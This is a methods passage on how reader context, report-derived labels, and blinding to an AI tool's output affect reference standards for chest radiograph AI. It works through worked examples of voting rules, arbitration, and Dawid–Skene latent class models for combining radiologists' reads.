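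In recent experiments with better reference standards, readers were still more accurate when they had the clinical history. Hernanz-Lobo and colleagues had their readers reassess the radiographs of 75 Spanish children, this time with each child's age, symptoms and any known contact with a tuberculosis patient. Sensitivity rose from 39.3% to 50.0% and specificity from 88.1% to 97.4%. It is not clear how much of this came from reading the images better, because a reader could have improved by using the history alone. Known contact is itself strong evidence of tuberculosis, and it was one of the criteria the study used to classify children without laboratory confirmation.

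*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* describes the largest experiment, which randomized whether radiologists reading 324 Stanford cases saw the clinical history (the reason for the examination, vital signs and laboratory results) and whether they saw AI predictions. The full dataset includes 227 radiologists, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026). Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that the history improved the radiologists' performance on average but the AI predictions did not.

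Knowing the clinical history probably makes readers more accurate about the patient overall. It also makes their labels harder to interpret, because a "yes" may rest partly on a reported fever rather than entirely on the image. If the target condition is a visible sign, relying on the history is a defect even when the answer is medically correct.

### Earlier images, other views and CT

Radiologists routinely compare a new image with old ones when they can, as 95.8% of those in *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital* said they did. The experimental evidence on how earlier images affect readers is much weaker than the evidence on clinical history, but some effects are likely. An old image can show that a shadow is a stable scar, or that a heart of borderline size has grown since last month. The panel's label then describes a change, which a tool that receives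 one image cannot detect. Earlier images also exist mainly for people who have been ill before, so labels will be better for those patients than for first-time visitors.

A lateral view, taken from the side, shows lung and lymph nodes that the heart hides on the frontal view. In Hernanz-Lobo and colleagues' study, adding a lateral view raised the readers' sensitivity from 39.1% to 53.6% among the children who had one, without a significant change in specificity. If a panel uses lateral views to label images for a tool that reads only frontal ones, each finding visible only from the side will count as a miss for the tool.

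The existence of a lateral view can also suggest the diagnosis. In the Spanish cohort, 41.6% of the children with tuberculosis had one, compared with 9.1% of those with pneumonia and 4.2% of the healthy controls. A reader who noticed this pattern could have used it to guess the diagnosis without looking at the lungs. The same problem arises when readers see any other information that doctors requested because they already suspected a disease.

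CT is the most informative addition, but it raises two problems. First, the disease can change between the two examinations, so the interval matters. *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* took its original labels from CT reports and limited the interval to 24 hours, whereas Kim and colleagues allowed up to a month. A month is fine for a scar but too long for edema or pneumonia. Second, readers who know the CT findings can mark lesions they would otherwise struggle to find, as in Kim and colleagues' study, so readers who have not seen the CT should judge whether a lesion is visible on the radiograph.

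### Display quality and expected prevalence

Ridhi and colleagues' comparison of digital files with smartphone photos shows what the display can do to a standard. A majority of the radiologists saw signs of tuberculosis in 681 of the 1,278 patients on the digital files but in only 626 on the photos. The tool's output on the digital files can be scored against either set of labels:

| Panel's labels come from | Positive labels | Positive percent agreement | Negative percent agreement |
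|---|---|---|---|
| Digital files | 681 | 92.2% | 82.1% |
| Smartphone photos | 626 | 94.1% | 77.6% |

The tool flagged the same 735 people in both rows. With the photo-based labels, more of them count as false alarms. Part of the difference must come from the inconsistent reader and not from the photos themselves, but a panel that reads on poor displays will presumably miss faint findings and make a sensitive tool look less specific. (Several of the study's authors work for Qure.ai, the tool's developer.)

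Readers' expectations about how many images are abnormal also affect their readings. Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, asked 33 radiologists to look for cancer on 47 radiographs, 10 of which contained a nodule. Each radiologist read the set under two of three conditions: told that the patients had previously had cancer, told that they were visa applicants, or given no history. Specificity was significantly lower for "previous cancer" than for "visa applicant", and nodule detection did not improve significantly.

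Validation sets often contain far more disease than a clinic would see, because investigators add positive cases to get a usable confidence interval. Readers who learn this may lower their threshold for reporting disease. Even a form that covers only pneumonia gives readers a hint, as Test and colleagues acknowledge of their own form.

Instructions to readers can deliberately have the same effect. In *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, the investigators told ten radiologists in India to imagine a screening center in a region where tuberculosis is endemic and to "read for high sensitivity". These radiologists were compared with the tool and did not set the reference standard. If a panel setting the standard received such an instruction, it would be part of the definition of a positive label, and anyone judging the study would need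 to know about it.

### Labels from the image and labels from the report

The radiologist who wrote the original report usually knew the patient's history and could look at earlier images. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) measured how much labels from reports differ from labels that readers make from the image alone in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*.

Fytas and colleagues compared radiologists' labels of images with their labels of written reports for 12 findings, using 650 frontal chest radiographs from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labeled each image without seeing the history or the report, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labeled the reports without seeing the images.

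The image-derived and report-derived labels each included positives that were negative in the other set. Of the 794 positive image-derived labels, 469 (59%) were negative according to the report. Of the 618 positive report-derived labels, 245 (40%) were negative according to the image. These are counts of labels, and one radiograph can contribute several.

Agreement between the image labels and the reports depended heavily on the finding. Kappa was about 0.55 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), which looks much the same whatever the patient's history. It was about 0.22 for consolidation, although the two consultants agreed almost perfectly (0.94) when reading the reports for it. Of 148 reports that recorded consolidation as present, 93 (63%) belonged to images without a positive label for it. For atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), 123 of 165 positive image labels (75%)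 had no positive counterpart in the report.

The history may explain the difference, but the study does not isolate its effect, and several other explanations fit the numbers. The senior radiologist's review of the disagreements partly supports the history as an explanation. Without it, one reader would call a white area "lung opacity" and another would call it "consolidation", whereas someone writing a report could use the history to choose between the terms.

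The most obvious reason for reports and image labels to disagree is omission. Radiologists write reports to answer a doctor's question, and they leave out small findings that don't bear on it. Fytas and colleagues recorded "not mentioned" separately when labeling reports, but their comparison appears to count it as negative. A minor atelectasis that the reporting radiologist saw but didn't mention would then look like a disagreement. This would explain why so many positive image labels for atelectasis are missing from the reports.

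The image labels were also unreliable. The two consultants' kappa for atelectasis on the images was only 0.15, and the senior radiologist almost always sided with the consultant who had marked it present, which increased the number of positives.

Evidence from the public MIMIC-CXR dataset suggests that clinical history is not the only cause of disagreement between labels. Fytas and colleagues labeled two sections of the same reports, the "Findings" (a description of the image) and the "Impression" (the conclusion). The same radiologist had written both sections of each report with the same history available, yet the average kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.31, and even for pleural effusion it was only 0.33. A study that takes labels from reports therefore has to state which section it used.

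Two other comparisons suggest that the gap can be small if the question is simple or the report must address each finding. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* classified 1,344 radiographs only as normal or abnormal. The majority vote of three radiologists agreed with the original reporting radiologist on 98.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.97. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) used an AI model trained on structured reports, in which radiologists who knew the history and other imaging graded a set of findings. The model agreed with the majority vote of six expert radiologists with a kappa of 0.86. This agreement is only indirect evidence about the model's training labels, but history alone probably did not make those labels very different from the experts'.

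The AI models that Fytas and colleagues tested scored differently depending on whether the reference labels came from images or reports. The average AUC for consolidation was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. For lung opacity, it was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.73 or 0.74 against the report labels. The models did better against the image labels even though most of them had trained on labels from reports.

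The choice also changed which model ranked first. Fytas and colleagues ranked the models under each set of labels and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Across all models, the correlation was about 0.96 for pleural effusion and 0.80 to 0.87 for atelectasis. But among fine-tuned vision-language models (models trained first on images paired with report text, then on labeled images), the correlation for atelectasis was about 0.21. The model that ranked first for atelectasis on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels. For consolidation, the model that ranked first on the image labels ranked thirteenth on the report labels.

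The figure of 0.21 is less dramatic than it sounds, because the fine-tuned models had similar AUCs and a small change in the labels can reorder nearly tied models. A hospital that didn't pick the best model might lose little performance, but a developer who advertises first place on a benchmark is relying on these small differences.

Fytas and colleagues note that all their labelers came from one institution and may share its conventions. They do not call either source better, because each helps answer a different question.

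If the panel sees the original report while reading, its labels will partly reflect that report. Readers may copy the report's mistakes, and they will find it hard to ignore its conclusion when judging the image. The report may also reflect the output of an AI tool if the hospital was already using one.

### The tool's output

The panel must not see the tool's output until the panel's labels are final, because readers who defer to the tool make it look better. Suppose a panel working alone would disagree with the tool on 60 of 1,000 images. If seeing the output leads the panel to adopt the tool's answer on 20 of those, agreement rises from 94% to 96% even though the tool has not improved. Nobody can tell from the final labels which 20 changed.

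Readers vary widely in how much they defer to an AI tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Some radiologists overruled the tool half the time, while others nearly always accepted its findings. Overall, they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. This decline could mean that they had learned when the tool was right, or that they had stopped checking as carefully. If their readings had been the reference standard, the tool's measured accuracy would have risen in either case.

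A reference standard should give no weight to the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists on average gave AI predictions too little weight, but they still gave them some. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they had seen themselves. When a reader and a tool both misread the same confusing shadow, the reader takes the tool's answer as a second opinion and becomes more confident in the error.

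Readers can also learn the tool's output indirectly, for example from marks left on the image, a worklist sorted by the tool's score, or a note that the tool flagged every case in the batch.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

Reading every image several times is expensive, so some investigators compare the tool's results with the original reports and send only the disagreements to a panel. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) used this design to test an Aidoc tool designed to detect pulmonary embolism on CT scans. It works the same way for radiographs.

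Langius-Wiffen and colleagues studied 3,316 patients. The tool and the report both found an embolism in 633 and both found none in 2,588. The researchers accepted these 3,221 answers as correct. Two readers reviewed the other 95 cases, and a third settled any disagreement. The readers concluded that the reports had missed 60 embolisms and the tool 23, and that the reports had 9 false positives and the tool 2. (These add up to 94, so one case is missing from the published counts.) The tool's sensitivity was 96.8% and that of the reports was 91.6%.

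The design cannot detect an embolism that both the tool and the radiologist missed, so the tool's sensitivity of 96.8% is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. If 1% of the 2,588 double negatives contained an embolism, there would be 26 more positives and the sensitivity would be 693/742, or 93.4%. At 2% it would be 90.2%. The design also cannot detect an overdiagnosis shared by the tool and the radiologist. If 5% of the 633 double positives were overdiagnoses, the tool's specificity would fall from 99.9% to about 98.7%.

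Langius-Wiffen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check these cases but argue that shared errors would not affect the comparison between the tool and the reports. This is nearly right, because counting the 26 extra embolisms would also lower the reports' sensitivity, to 88.4%, and would shrink the tool's lead only from 5.2 to 5.0 percentage points.

The larger threat to the comparison is that the reviewing readers saw both the report and the tool's output. They sided with the tool in 69 of the 94 cases. Of the 60 embolisms that the reports had missed, 46 were in the smallest branches of the arteries, where, as the study notes, readers often disagree and overdiagnosis is common. If readers who had not seen the tool's marks would have rejected 20 of the 60, the tool's lead in sensitivity would fall to about 2.4 points, and its specificity would be 99.2%, below the reports' 99.7%. One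 important safeguard, however, was that the hospital used no AI for pulmonary embolism when its radiologists wrote the reports.

A modest amount of extra reading would fix most of this. The investigators could shuffle a random sample of the agreed cases in with the disputed ones and have readers label them all without seeing the report or the tool's output. If readers checked 300 of the 2,588 cases that were negative on both and found no embolism, the true rate among all 2,588 would probably be below about 1%, which would put the tool's sensitivity between roughly 93% and 97%. If they did find some, each would have to count as 2,588/300, or about 8.6, patients in the final calculation.

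### When the panel should know more than the tool

If a developer claims that a tool can tell whether a patient has a disease, the panel should have as much good evidence as possible, including information the tool never received. Some developers consider this unfair, but users need to know how often the tool will miss people who have the disease.

When the claim is about a sign on the image, the panel should see the same image or images as the tool and nothing else about the patient, because any extra information would change what the label means. Readers without the patient's history will also answer more consistently when the image alone can settle the question, so "lung opacity" is a safer label for them than "consolidation".

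| Reader context | Target condition is a sign on this image | Target condition is a disease, or a finding that should change care |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical history | Withhold | Show before the reader opens the image |
| Earlier and later images | Withhold | Show, and record which patients had none |
| Lateral view | Show only if the tool receives it | Show if it exists |
| CT | Withhold | Show, with the interval between the examinations |
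| Display | Original digital file on a diagnostic monitor | The same |
| Share of positives in the set | Withhold | Withhold |
| Original report | Withhold | Withhold until readers have recorded their own opinion |
| Tool's output | Withhold | Withhold |

The original file is the right choice for the panel even when the tool will work from phone photos, because any detail lost in the photo is a limitation of the tool in use.

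Some studies need labels made both with and without the clinical history. An easy way to get them is to have each reader label the image alone, lock the answer, and then open the history, but this probably loses much of the history's benefit. In a 1994 experiment that Castillo and colleagues describe, nine readers had an AUC of 0.675 without a history and 0.745 when they received it before viewing the image, but only 0.693 when they received it afterward. Using separate panels avoids this problem, as does having the same panel read the images again several months later in a new order.

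## Combining independent reads by a voting rule or a statistical model

When a panel has finished reading, every image has several votes but needs a single label. Investigators usually count the votes by a fixed rule:

- Majority vote: the finding counts as present if more than half of the panel marked it.
- Any-reader rule: the finding counts as present if at least one reader marked it. Duggan and colleagues call this "maximum sensitivity".
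- Unanimity: the finding counts as present only if every reader marked it.
- Arbitration: two readers read every image, and a third settles the images on which they disagree.

The alternative is a statistical model that estimates how reliable each reader is and weights the votes accordingly.

### The same votes under each rule

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a finding, and each of three readers marks 70% of the images that show it and 5% of those that don't (a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%). Suppose also that their errors are independent, so when one reader misses a finding, the others are no more likely than usual to miss it.

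A majority vote catches the finding if all three readers mark it or if exactly two do. Any one of the three could be the reader who misses it, so the sensitivity of the majority vote is

$$3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 + 0.7^3 = 0.441 + 0.343 = 0.784$$

The any-reader rule misses the finding only if all three readers miss it, which has probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$. But an image without the finding gets the right label only if all three readers leave it unmarked, which has probability $0.95^3 = 0.857$. Requiring unanimity almost never produces a false positive, but the probability that all three readers mark a real finding is only $0.7^3 = 0.343$.

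The counts in this table are averages over many such panels, so they are not whole numbers.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | True positive labels | Missed findings | False positive labels | Wrong labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 70.0% | 95.0% | 70.0 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 75.0 |
| Majority vote | 78.4% | 99.3% | 78.4 | 21.6 | 6.5 | 28.1 |
| Any-reader rule | 97.3% | 85.7% | 97.3 | 2.7 | 128.4 | 131.1 |
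| Unanimity | 34.3% | almost 100% | 34.3 | 65.7 | 0.1 | 65.8 |

With these readers, the majority vote is the best of the three rules. It still misses more than a fifth of the findings, so its main advantage over a single reader is that it removes most of the false positives. The any-reader rule produces about 226 positive labels, more than half of them wrong.

Rare findings are harder to label under every rule. If only 10 of the 1,000 images showed the finding, the majority vote would produce about 15 positive labels, about 7 of them false. The any-reader rule would produce about 151, with 141 of them false. A specificity that looks excellent for a common finding can therefore be inadequate for a rare one, such as pneumothorax in a screening program.

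An even number of readers makes the majority vote stricter. A four-reader panel needs three positive votes for a majority, so its sensitivity would be 65.2%, lower than with three readers. With two readers, majority vote and unanimity are the same rule. Investigators who can't avoid an even number, for example because one reader skipped some images, need to decide in advance how to classify ties.

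Arbitration gives the same labels as a majority vote of three if the third reader is as good as the other two and reads without seeing their answers. When the first two agree, a third vote cannot change the outcome. In the example, the first two readers disagree on about 128 images, so the third reads only those instead of all 1,000. In Ridhi and colleagues' study of tuberculosis signs, a third radiologist likewise read only the pairs of images on which the first two disagreed.

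In many studies, the arbiter is more experienced than the first two readers. An arbiter with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would raise the panel's sensitivity to 86.8% and reduce the false positives to about 3. Even a perfect arbiter could not raise the sensitivity above 91%, because the first two readers both miss 9 of the 100 findings and the arbiter never sees those images.

The arbiter sees only the 128 disputed images, about a third of which show the finding, compared with a tenth of the whole set. An arbiter who knows this may report the finding more readily on doubtful images, as the radiologists in Littlefair and colleagues' experiment did when they expected cancer. Mixing in some images on which the first two readers agreed would reduce this effect.

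### Matching the rule to the kind of disagreement

The example assumes that a reader marks 5% of the images without the finding. For findings that people overlook but rarely imagine, such as a rib fracture, the false positive rate may be much lower. If it were 0.5%, the any-reader rule would produce about 16 wrong labels and the majority vote about 22. The two rules produce equal numbers of wrong labels at a rate of about 0.7%. Below that rate, a lone positive vote usually means that one reader saw something the others missed. This fits the results of Duggan and colleagues, whose two panels agreed on fractures more often under the any-reader rule than under majority vote.

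The break-even point depends on prevalence and the readers' sensitivity. It also applies only if a missed finding and a false positive harm the standard equally. A pilot with CT-confirmed cases, like the one suggested earlier for choosing readers, can show whether the panel's false positive rate is low enough.

The any-reader rule is a poor choice when readers disagree about the threshold for calling a finding. Suppose three readers differ only in how prominent the lung markings must be to count as edema. The panel's threshold is that of the most lenient reader under the any-reader rule, the strictest under unanimity, and the middle one under majority vote. Majority vote is usually preferable here because one unusually lenient or strict reader cannot move the threshold far. The threshold under the any-reader rule also depends on panel size, because each added reader might be more lenient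 than the rest.

If readers record a grade or a measurement, investigators can take the median instead of first reducing each answer to yes or no. If three readers grade edema as none, mild and moderate, the median is mild. Investigators can then apply the written definition to the median, and they can change the cut-off later without having the images reread.

A majority vote can be misleading when readers see the same abnormality but classify it differently. Suppose all three readers see the same white patch, and one marks consolidation, one edema and one atelectasis. Each finding gets one vote out of three, so the majority vote labels all three as absent, even though every reader considered the image abnormal. The any-reader rule produces the opposite error by labeling all three as present.

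Voting in two stages avoids this. The panel first votes on a broad category such as "lung opacity" and, if that category wins, votes on the specific kind. If the second vote has no winner, the label can remain "opacity, kind uncertain". A tool meant to detect consolidation cannot be scored unambiguously on such an image, but the image at least doesn't count as normal.

No single rule suits nodules, which are prone to all three kinds of disagreement. The any-reader rule would count many harmless shadows as nodules, while majority vote would exclude nodules that only one reader noticed. A study can use different rules for different findings, as long as the investigators choose them before they see the tool's results.

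### Panel size and shared errors

If readers' errors are independent, a larger panel reliably improves a majority vote. By majority vote, eleven readers with the sensitivity in the example would catch 92% of the findings, and 21 readers would catch 97%. But some findings are hard for everybody. *Do as AI say*, a study of how doctors respond to advice on chest radiographs, notes that readers often miss disease at the tops of the lungs and behind the heart, and that overlapping ribs can look like a nodule.

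Suppose that 20 of the 100 findings are so well hidden that no reader ever marks them. Each reader marks 87.5% of the other 80, so each still has an overall sensitivity of 70%.

| Readers | Sensitivity of majority vote, independent errors | Sensitivity of majority vote, 20 findings hidden from everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% |
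| 21 | 97.4% | 80.0% |

With hidden findings, sensitivity cannot exceed 80%, and three readers already achieve most of that. The any-reader rule doesn't help, since three readers using it would also catch only about 80 of the findings and would still produce 128 false positives. Five readers would produce 204 false positives.

*Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards* (Ominde, Sande and colleagues, 2018) reports a check for errors on which both readers agreed, made during a vaccine study in Kilifi, Kenya. Two readers independently checked 2,714 chest radiographs of children for pneumonia, defined for the study as consolidation or fluid around the lung. A panel of three experienced radiologists then reviewed every image on which the readers disagreed about any finding, plus a random sample of 232 on which they agreed. Both readers had called 205 of these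 232 images negative for pneumonia, but the panel found pneumonia in 13 of them (6.3%). The panel confirmed pneumonia in all 27 images that both readers had called positive.

Arbitration of the disagreements alone would never have reached those 13 images. If the rate was the same among all of the roughly 1,560 images that the readers agreed were negative, about 100 children with pneumonia on the radiograph counted as negative, in addition to the 626 whom the study counted as positive. (The estimate is rough, and anything from about 60 to 165 would be compatible with the sample.)

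Measured against the arbiters, the readers had sensitivities of 69% and 73% and specificities of 96% and 95%, close to those in the worked example. Two readers who made independent errors at those rates would agree on about 83% of the images. The Kilifi readers agreed on 89%, so they probably made many of the same errors. Mistakes by the arbiters could account for part of the gap, because when the arbiters misread an image that both readers read correctly, both readers are marked wrong.

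All five people had attended the same training course, and the arbiters discussed disagreements with the two readers after each batch of about 100 images. This training is a sensible way to reduce disagreement over the threshold for calling a finding present, but it can also lead readers to miss the same findings.

Large groups of radiologists can also be wrong together. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* compared a commercial tool with radiologists on radiographs of many parts of the body. More than half of the radiologists misdiagnosed each of 20 radiographs (7%). The tool was also wrong on 10 of these, missing an abnormality in nine and reporting a false one in the tenth. Using a majority vote of those radiologists as the reference standard would presumably have hidden most of the tool's 10 errors and counted most of its 10 correct answers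 as mistakes. Most of the shared errors concerned bones and joints, so the 7% is not an estimate for chest findings.

If each reader has less than a 50% chance of being right about an image, adding readers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A recent experiment with bone radiographs, published in the journal *Radiology*, suggests that such images exist. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Tzur Guetta, 2026), a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet, describes the experiment. Eyal Bercovich (University of Haifa and Rambam hospital) and Rakefet Ackerman (Technion), who led it, asked 28 radiologists and 50 other medical professionals, including orthopedists and pediatricians, to decide whether radiographs showed a bone tumor or normal bone. The test set contained 48 images, and the analysis covered 2,806 decisions. On the difficult cases, participants were right about 37% of the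 time but reported about 80% confidence.

Guessing between tumor and normal would be right half the time, so the difficult images must have consistently misled people. If each vote on an image had a 37% chance of being right, a majority vote among three independent readers would be right 31% of the time, and one among eleven only 18%. Giving more weight to confident readers would not necessarily help, because people were still highly confident on the images they got wrong.

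The 37% figure should not be applied to a panel of thoracic radiologists, because the participants were looking for bone tumors and many weren't radiologists. The average may also combine images that nearly everyone got wrong with others that most people got right. If the researchers classed images as difficult because many participants got them wrong, that choice partly explains the low figure.

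Investigators can reduce some shared errors by choosing readers who trained in different places and giving them good displays. For disease that is invisible on the radiograph, one CT may improve the reference standard more than ten extra readers would.

### Weighting votes with the Dawid–Skene model

Voting rules give every reader equal weight, although some readers are much more accurate than others. A latent class model estimates each reader's error rates together with the true labels, which are called "latent" because nobody observes them directly. The best-known version is the Dawid–Skene model, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979.

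The difficulty is circular. With the true labels, it would be easy to calculate each reader's sensitivity and specificity. With the readers' sensitivity and specificity, it would be easy to calculate how likely each image is to show the finding. The model starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations:

1. Give each image a starting probability $p_i$ of showing the finding, usually the share of readers who marked it.
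2. Use these probabilities to estimate the prevalence and each reader's error rates. An image with a probability of 0.67 counts as two-thirds of a positive image and one-third of a negative one.
3. Use the estimated prevalence and error rates to recompute each image's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 2, let $v_{ij}$ be 1 if reader $j$ marked image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The prevalence is the average of the $p_i$, and the reader's estimated sensitivity $s_j$ and specificity $c_j$ are

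$$s_j = \frac{\sum_i p_i v_{ij}}{\sum_i p_i}, \qquad c_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)(1-v_{ij})}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. With the error rates from the worked example and a prevalence of 10%, an image with two positive votes and one negative vote has a probability of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.0147}{0.0147 + 0.0021} \approx 0.87$$

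The numerator is the chance that an image shows the finding and gets those votes. The second term in the denominator is the chance that an image lacks the finding and gets the same votes.

The model doesn't know the error rates in advance, but in this example it can recover them. If the 1,000 images have the expected mix of votes, the first round of estimates gives a prevalence of 11.5%, a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 95.2%. Further rounds bring these to the true values of 10%, 70% and 95%, and the probabilities change as follows:

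| Positive votes | Images | Starting probability | After one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 34 | 100% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 51 | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| 1 of 3 | 141 | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| 0 of 3 | 774 | 0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

If the investigators label every image above 50% as positive, the result is identical to a majority vote. But the model's probabilities also show that a lone positive vote is wrong about seven times out of eight.

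A statistical model's labels can differ from a majority vote when the readers differ in skill. Suppose one reader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, while the other two have 60% and 90%. At a prevalence of 10%, an image that only the strong reader marks has a 66% probability of showing the finding, and an image that only the two weaker readers mark has a 29% probability. The model's label matches the strong reader's in both cases. The model would give about 19 wrong labels per 1,000 images, and a majority vote about 31. All the final labels would then be the strong reader's, so the investigators would be relying heavily on the model's estimate of that reader's skill.

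The model's label can also differ from the majority vote when prevalence is low. With the original three readers and a prevalence of 1%, two positive votes out of three give a 38% probability of pneumothorax, so the model would label the image negative. This is correct on average, but it may surprise a clinician that the standard counts an image as clear when two of three radiologists marked a pneumothorax on it.

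### How many readers the model needs

Three readers who each answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of votes. The proportions of images with each pattern must add up to one, so only seven of them are free to vary. The model also has seven unknowns (the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities), so three readers are just enough to estimate it.

Two readers produce four patterns and three free proportions, but the model has five unknowns. Many different combinations of prevalence and accuracy then fit the votes perfectly. For example, two readers with the error rates above would both mark about 51 of the 1,000 images, disagree on about 128 and leave about 821 unmarked. These numbers have at least three explanations:

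| Images with the finding | Each reader's sensitivity | Each reader's specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 95% |
| 258 | 45% | 100% |
| 46 | 100% | 93% |

In the second row, readers never raise a false alarm, so every lone positive vote is correct. In the third, they never miss a finding, so every lone positive vote is wrong. The votes alone can't be used to tell which row is correct. Software will still return an answer for two readers, but its starting values or built-in assumptions determine how it treats the disputed images.

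With exactly three readers, the model has no data left over to test its assumptions. Four readers supply 15 free proportions for nine unknowns, which allows some checking. For instance, if the model predicts that all four readers will agree on 30 positive images and they agree on 50, its assumptions don't fit the data.

Even with enough patterns, an estimate can still be imprecise. If only 10 images in the set show the finding, each reader's sensitivity is estimated from about 10 images, even if the panel has read thousands of negative ones. The investigators must also assume that readers do better than chance, because otherwise the model would fit equally well with "present" and "absent" swapped.

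### When the errors are not independent

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that reads are conditionally independent. Among images that show the finding, knowing that one reader marked it does not help predict whether another did, and the same holds among images that don't show it. This assumption fails when the finding is harder to see on some radiographs than on others. It can also fail when readers share their training, see the same misleading clinical history or discuss cases before voting.

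When readers share errors, the model tends to count their agreement as accuracy. In the earlier variation, 20 of the 100 findings were invisible to every reader. The votes on those images look the same as votes on healthy lungs, so the model would report about 80 images with the finding and a sensitivity of about 87.5% for each reader, when the true sensitivity is 70%.

Two readers with the same habits can also outvote a better-informed third. In an extreme case, readers A and B have the accuracy in the worked example but always give the same answer, while reader C makes independent errors at the same rates. The model fits these votes perfectly by treating A and B as infallible, so every final label is the answer they gave. It also estimates C's sensitivity as 45% instead of 70%, because A and B marked many images that C did not. The only panel member who routinely looks behind the heart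 could be outvoted and underrated in the same way, though to a lesser degree.

The Dawid–Skene model has supplied the reference standard for a commercial chest radiograph tool. In *The Performance of a Deep Learning-Based Automatic Measurement Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a tool that measures the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. A ratio above 0.50 usually counts as an enlarged heart. Two thoracic radiologists each measured 160 radiographs twice, a month apart. The researchers converted the measurements into four sets of yes-or-no labels and combined them using Dawid–Skene.

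The four sets of labels came from two radiologists who each read the images twice, so they were not independent. Each radiologist's repeated measurements agreed very closely, with correlations of 0.988 and 0.977. If a radiologist tends to place the edge of the heart slightly too far out, the error will probably appear in both sessions, and the model will count it as two separate opinions. When the two radiologists consistently disagreed about an image, the labels split two against two, and the model's estimate of their reliability decided the result.

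Converting the measurements to yes or no also discarded useful information. The radiologists' median ratios were between 0.499 and 0.511, so the cut-off fell in the middle of the data. Readings of 0.499 and 0.501 counted as a disagreement, while readings of 0.51 and 0.65 counted as agreement.

Kim, Lee and colleagues also scored the tool against the median of the four measurements, which avoids this loss:

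| Standard | Images with an enlarged heart | Tool's sensitivity | Tool's specificity | Tool's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | 82 | 96.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Median of the measurements | 84 | 97.6% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

The numbers of images in the table are calculated from the published percentages. At least four of the 160 labels must have changed between the two standards, which moved the specificity by 3.5 percentage points. Neither standard is demonstrably closer to the truth, although the median is the more natural choice for a measurement.

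More complex latent class models can allow for shared errors, for example by giving each image its own level of difficulty. They have more unknowns, so they need more readers. Models with different assumptions about shared errors can also fit the same votes about equally well while giving different accuracy estimates.

For a panel of three, majority vote is generally the better main standard because anyone can recompute it and it needs no assumptions about error rates. A latent class model is useful as a second analysis, and becomes more attractive with five or more readers, or when readers have seen different images and clearly differ in skill.

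### The Cambridge comparison of combining methods

Fytas and colleagues also used their 650 Cambridge radiographs to test several ways of combining labels. They applied each to the two consultants' image labels and measured how well the result matched the final labels, which included the senior radiologist's decisions on the disputed images.

Two of the methods were simple rules. The any-reader rule labeled a finding as positive if either consultant marked it, and the other rule required both to mark it. Besides Dawid–Skene, Fytas and colleagues tried MACE, a related model from research on crowdsourced labels. MACE assumes that each reader sometimes knows the answer and otherwise guesses according to a personal pattern, and it gives less weight to readers who appear to guess often.

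| Method | Kappa with the final labels, atelectasis | Kappa with the final labels, consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Either consultant positive | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |
| MACE | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Both consultants positive | 0.21 | 0.57 |

For atelectasis, the any-reader rule and MACE appear excellent and Dawid–Skene nearly useless, but this probably has more to do with the senior radiologist than with the methods. When the two consultants agreed, their shared answer became the final label, and the methods could hardly get it wrong. The scores therefore depend almost entirely on the images on which the consultants disagreed. For atelectasis, the senior radiologist nearly always sided with the consultant who had marked the finding, which is what the any-reader rule does.

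An adjudicator with a stricter threshold would have reversed the ranking. If the senior radiologist had usually sided with the consultant who left the finding unmarked, the rule requiring both consultants to mark it would have scored about 0.90. The experiment shows which method best matches one person's decisions, but checking whether those decisions were right would require CT or another independent source.

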